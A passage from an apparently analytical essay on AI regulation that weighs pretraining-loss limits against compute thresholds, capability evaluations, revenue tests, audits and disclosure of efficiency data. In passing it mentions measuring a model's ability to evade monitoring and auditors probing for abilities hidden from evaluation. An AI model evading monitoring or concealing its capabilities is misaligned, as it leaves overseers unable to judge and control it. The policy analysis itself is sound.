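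The third objection is that a rule restricting only pretraining will lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practice tasks, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore slow progress but still make the resulting models less trustworthy.

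Loss has limits as a metric, but they don't make it worse than compute. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan calling loss "still a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute".

#### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov gives the only quantitative estimate. The regression on open-weight models used loss and release date to predict ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores did overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held at the leading laboratories, freezing pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers would move people and chips from pretraining to post-training.

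Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, and there are reasons to expect errors in both directions. GPT-4o and o3 came out less than a year apart and differ by 22 points at almost the same loss, so a limit set at GPT-4o's level would hardly have slowed OpenAI in that period. On the other hand, some of the open models probably improved by learning from the outputs of closed models with much better pretraining. A limit that applied to everyone would also stop the closed models from improving in pretraining, and the open models' gains might shrink.

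Larsen and colleagues also suggest that existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers. Such a system could then find ways to build more capable models without crossing the limit.

They also worry about research that continues while the limit holds. Developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods but couldn't fully use them. If methods improved tenfold during a one-year limit, whoever broke the agreement could immediately train a model with ten times the effective compute, and anyone who stole the methods would gain the whole year's progress at once. Lorica notes that Anthropic similarly says developers could use the time to find better ways to train.

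This would affect developers unequally. A company with many chips could run thousands of experiments during the pause while its published loss stayed level with everyone else's. A limit on loss could therefore hide a growing gap in efficiency until the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would also like to restrict research on pretraining methods, but they support the proposal even without that restriction because they think a delay would still be useful.

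### Triggers based on capabilities or on the developer

Kaplan would measure three things in addition to pretraining loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each measurement would apply equally to efficient and wasteful developers. Kaplan acknowledges that developers can manipulate capability scores too, but says they lose more by doing so, presumably because a model that does badly on useful tasks is harder to sell.

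The main drawback is that a regulator knows a model's capabilities only once the model exists, when a company may already be using it internally or a thief may have copied it. Compute gives some advance warning. Loss is somewhere in between, because researchers can measure it during pretraining and use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Evaluations also have to account for changes in how people use a model. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model far more capable at programming by giving it tools, with no further training.

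Officials can't test every model in depth, so it might be sensible to use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would include Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek's R1, as well as many harmless models, but inclusion alone would require only a test. An efficient developer could still build a strong model with less compute than the threshold, but it would need a much larger efficiency advantage than it would under a higher threshold.

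Epoch AI also suggests regulating whole organizations, so that nobody has to decide exactly which operations count toward which model. SB 53's revenue test is a small step in this direction, but it only adds duties for companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. It therefore misses a rich company whose models are all efficient enough to stay below that threshold. A revenue test would also miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

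Total spending on research compute might be a better trigger for rules aimed at the leading developers. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs in 2024, so a company with a similar split could cut the compute for its final runs tenfold and its total would fall by less than 10 percent. But a follower can build a capable model with a small research budget by copying published methods or distilling a rival's model, and a threshold based on revenue or total compute would miss it.

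All of these rules need somebody outside the company to check the figures. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors who can read the training code and data, and who can train a model they suspect a little further to reveal abilities its developer has hidden. They note that Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to judge compliance. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would make different companies' losses comparable for the first time. California legislators, however, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 before they passed SB 53, according to the Assembly's analysis.

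### Whether publishing efficiency data helps rivals

More openness about efficiency would help with almost every rule discussed here. California's officials could update their threshold with real figures, and negotiators could estimate how small a dangerous cluster might be. Developers could see whether their rivals were slowing down, which makes restraint easier to sustain in several of the race models.

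Rivals also learn something from what a developer discloses. Pachocki judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this drawback for OpenAI's losses, whereas Anthropic had decided the other way when it redacted METR's report.

How much a rival gains depends on what a company publishes. Rivals can copy a published method directly. They learn only that something is possible from a loss figure or a statement that a leading model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that can still keep them from giving up on a promising direction or wasting chips on an oversized run. If it saved a follower three months of research, the efficiency gain would be 1.3-fold when methods improve threefold a year and 1.8-fold when they improve tenfold. These gains are real but small compared with the estimated differences between developers. The gain could be larger if a number points to a particular breakthrough,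 which only the company publishing it can judge beforehand.

Companies could give training compute and loss to a regulator or an evaluator in confidence, and the evaluator could publish only whether a model is over a limit. Kaplan says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage. This sharing would let the leading companies compare their models properly, but if they keep the figures among themselves, any benefit to research will go to the companies that are already ahead.
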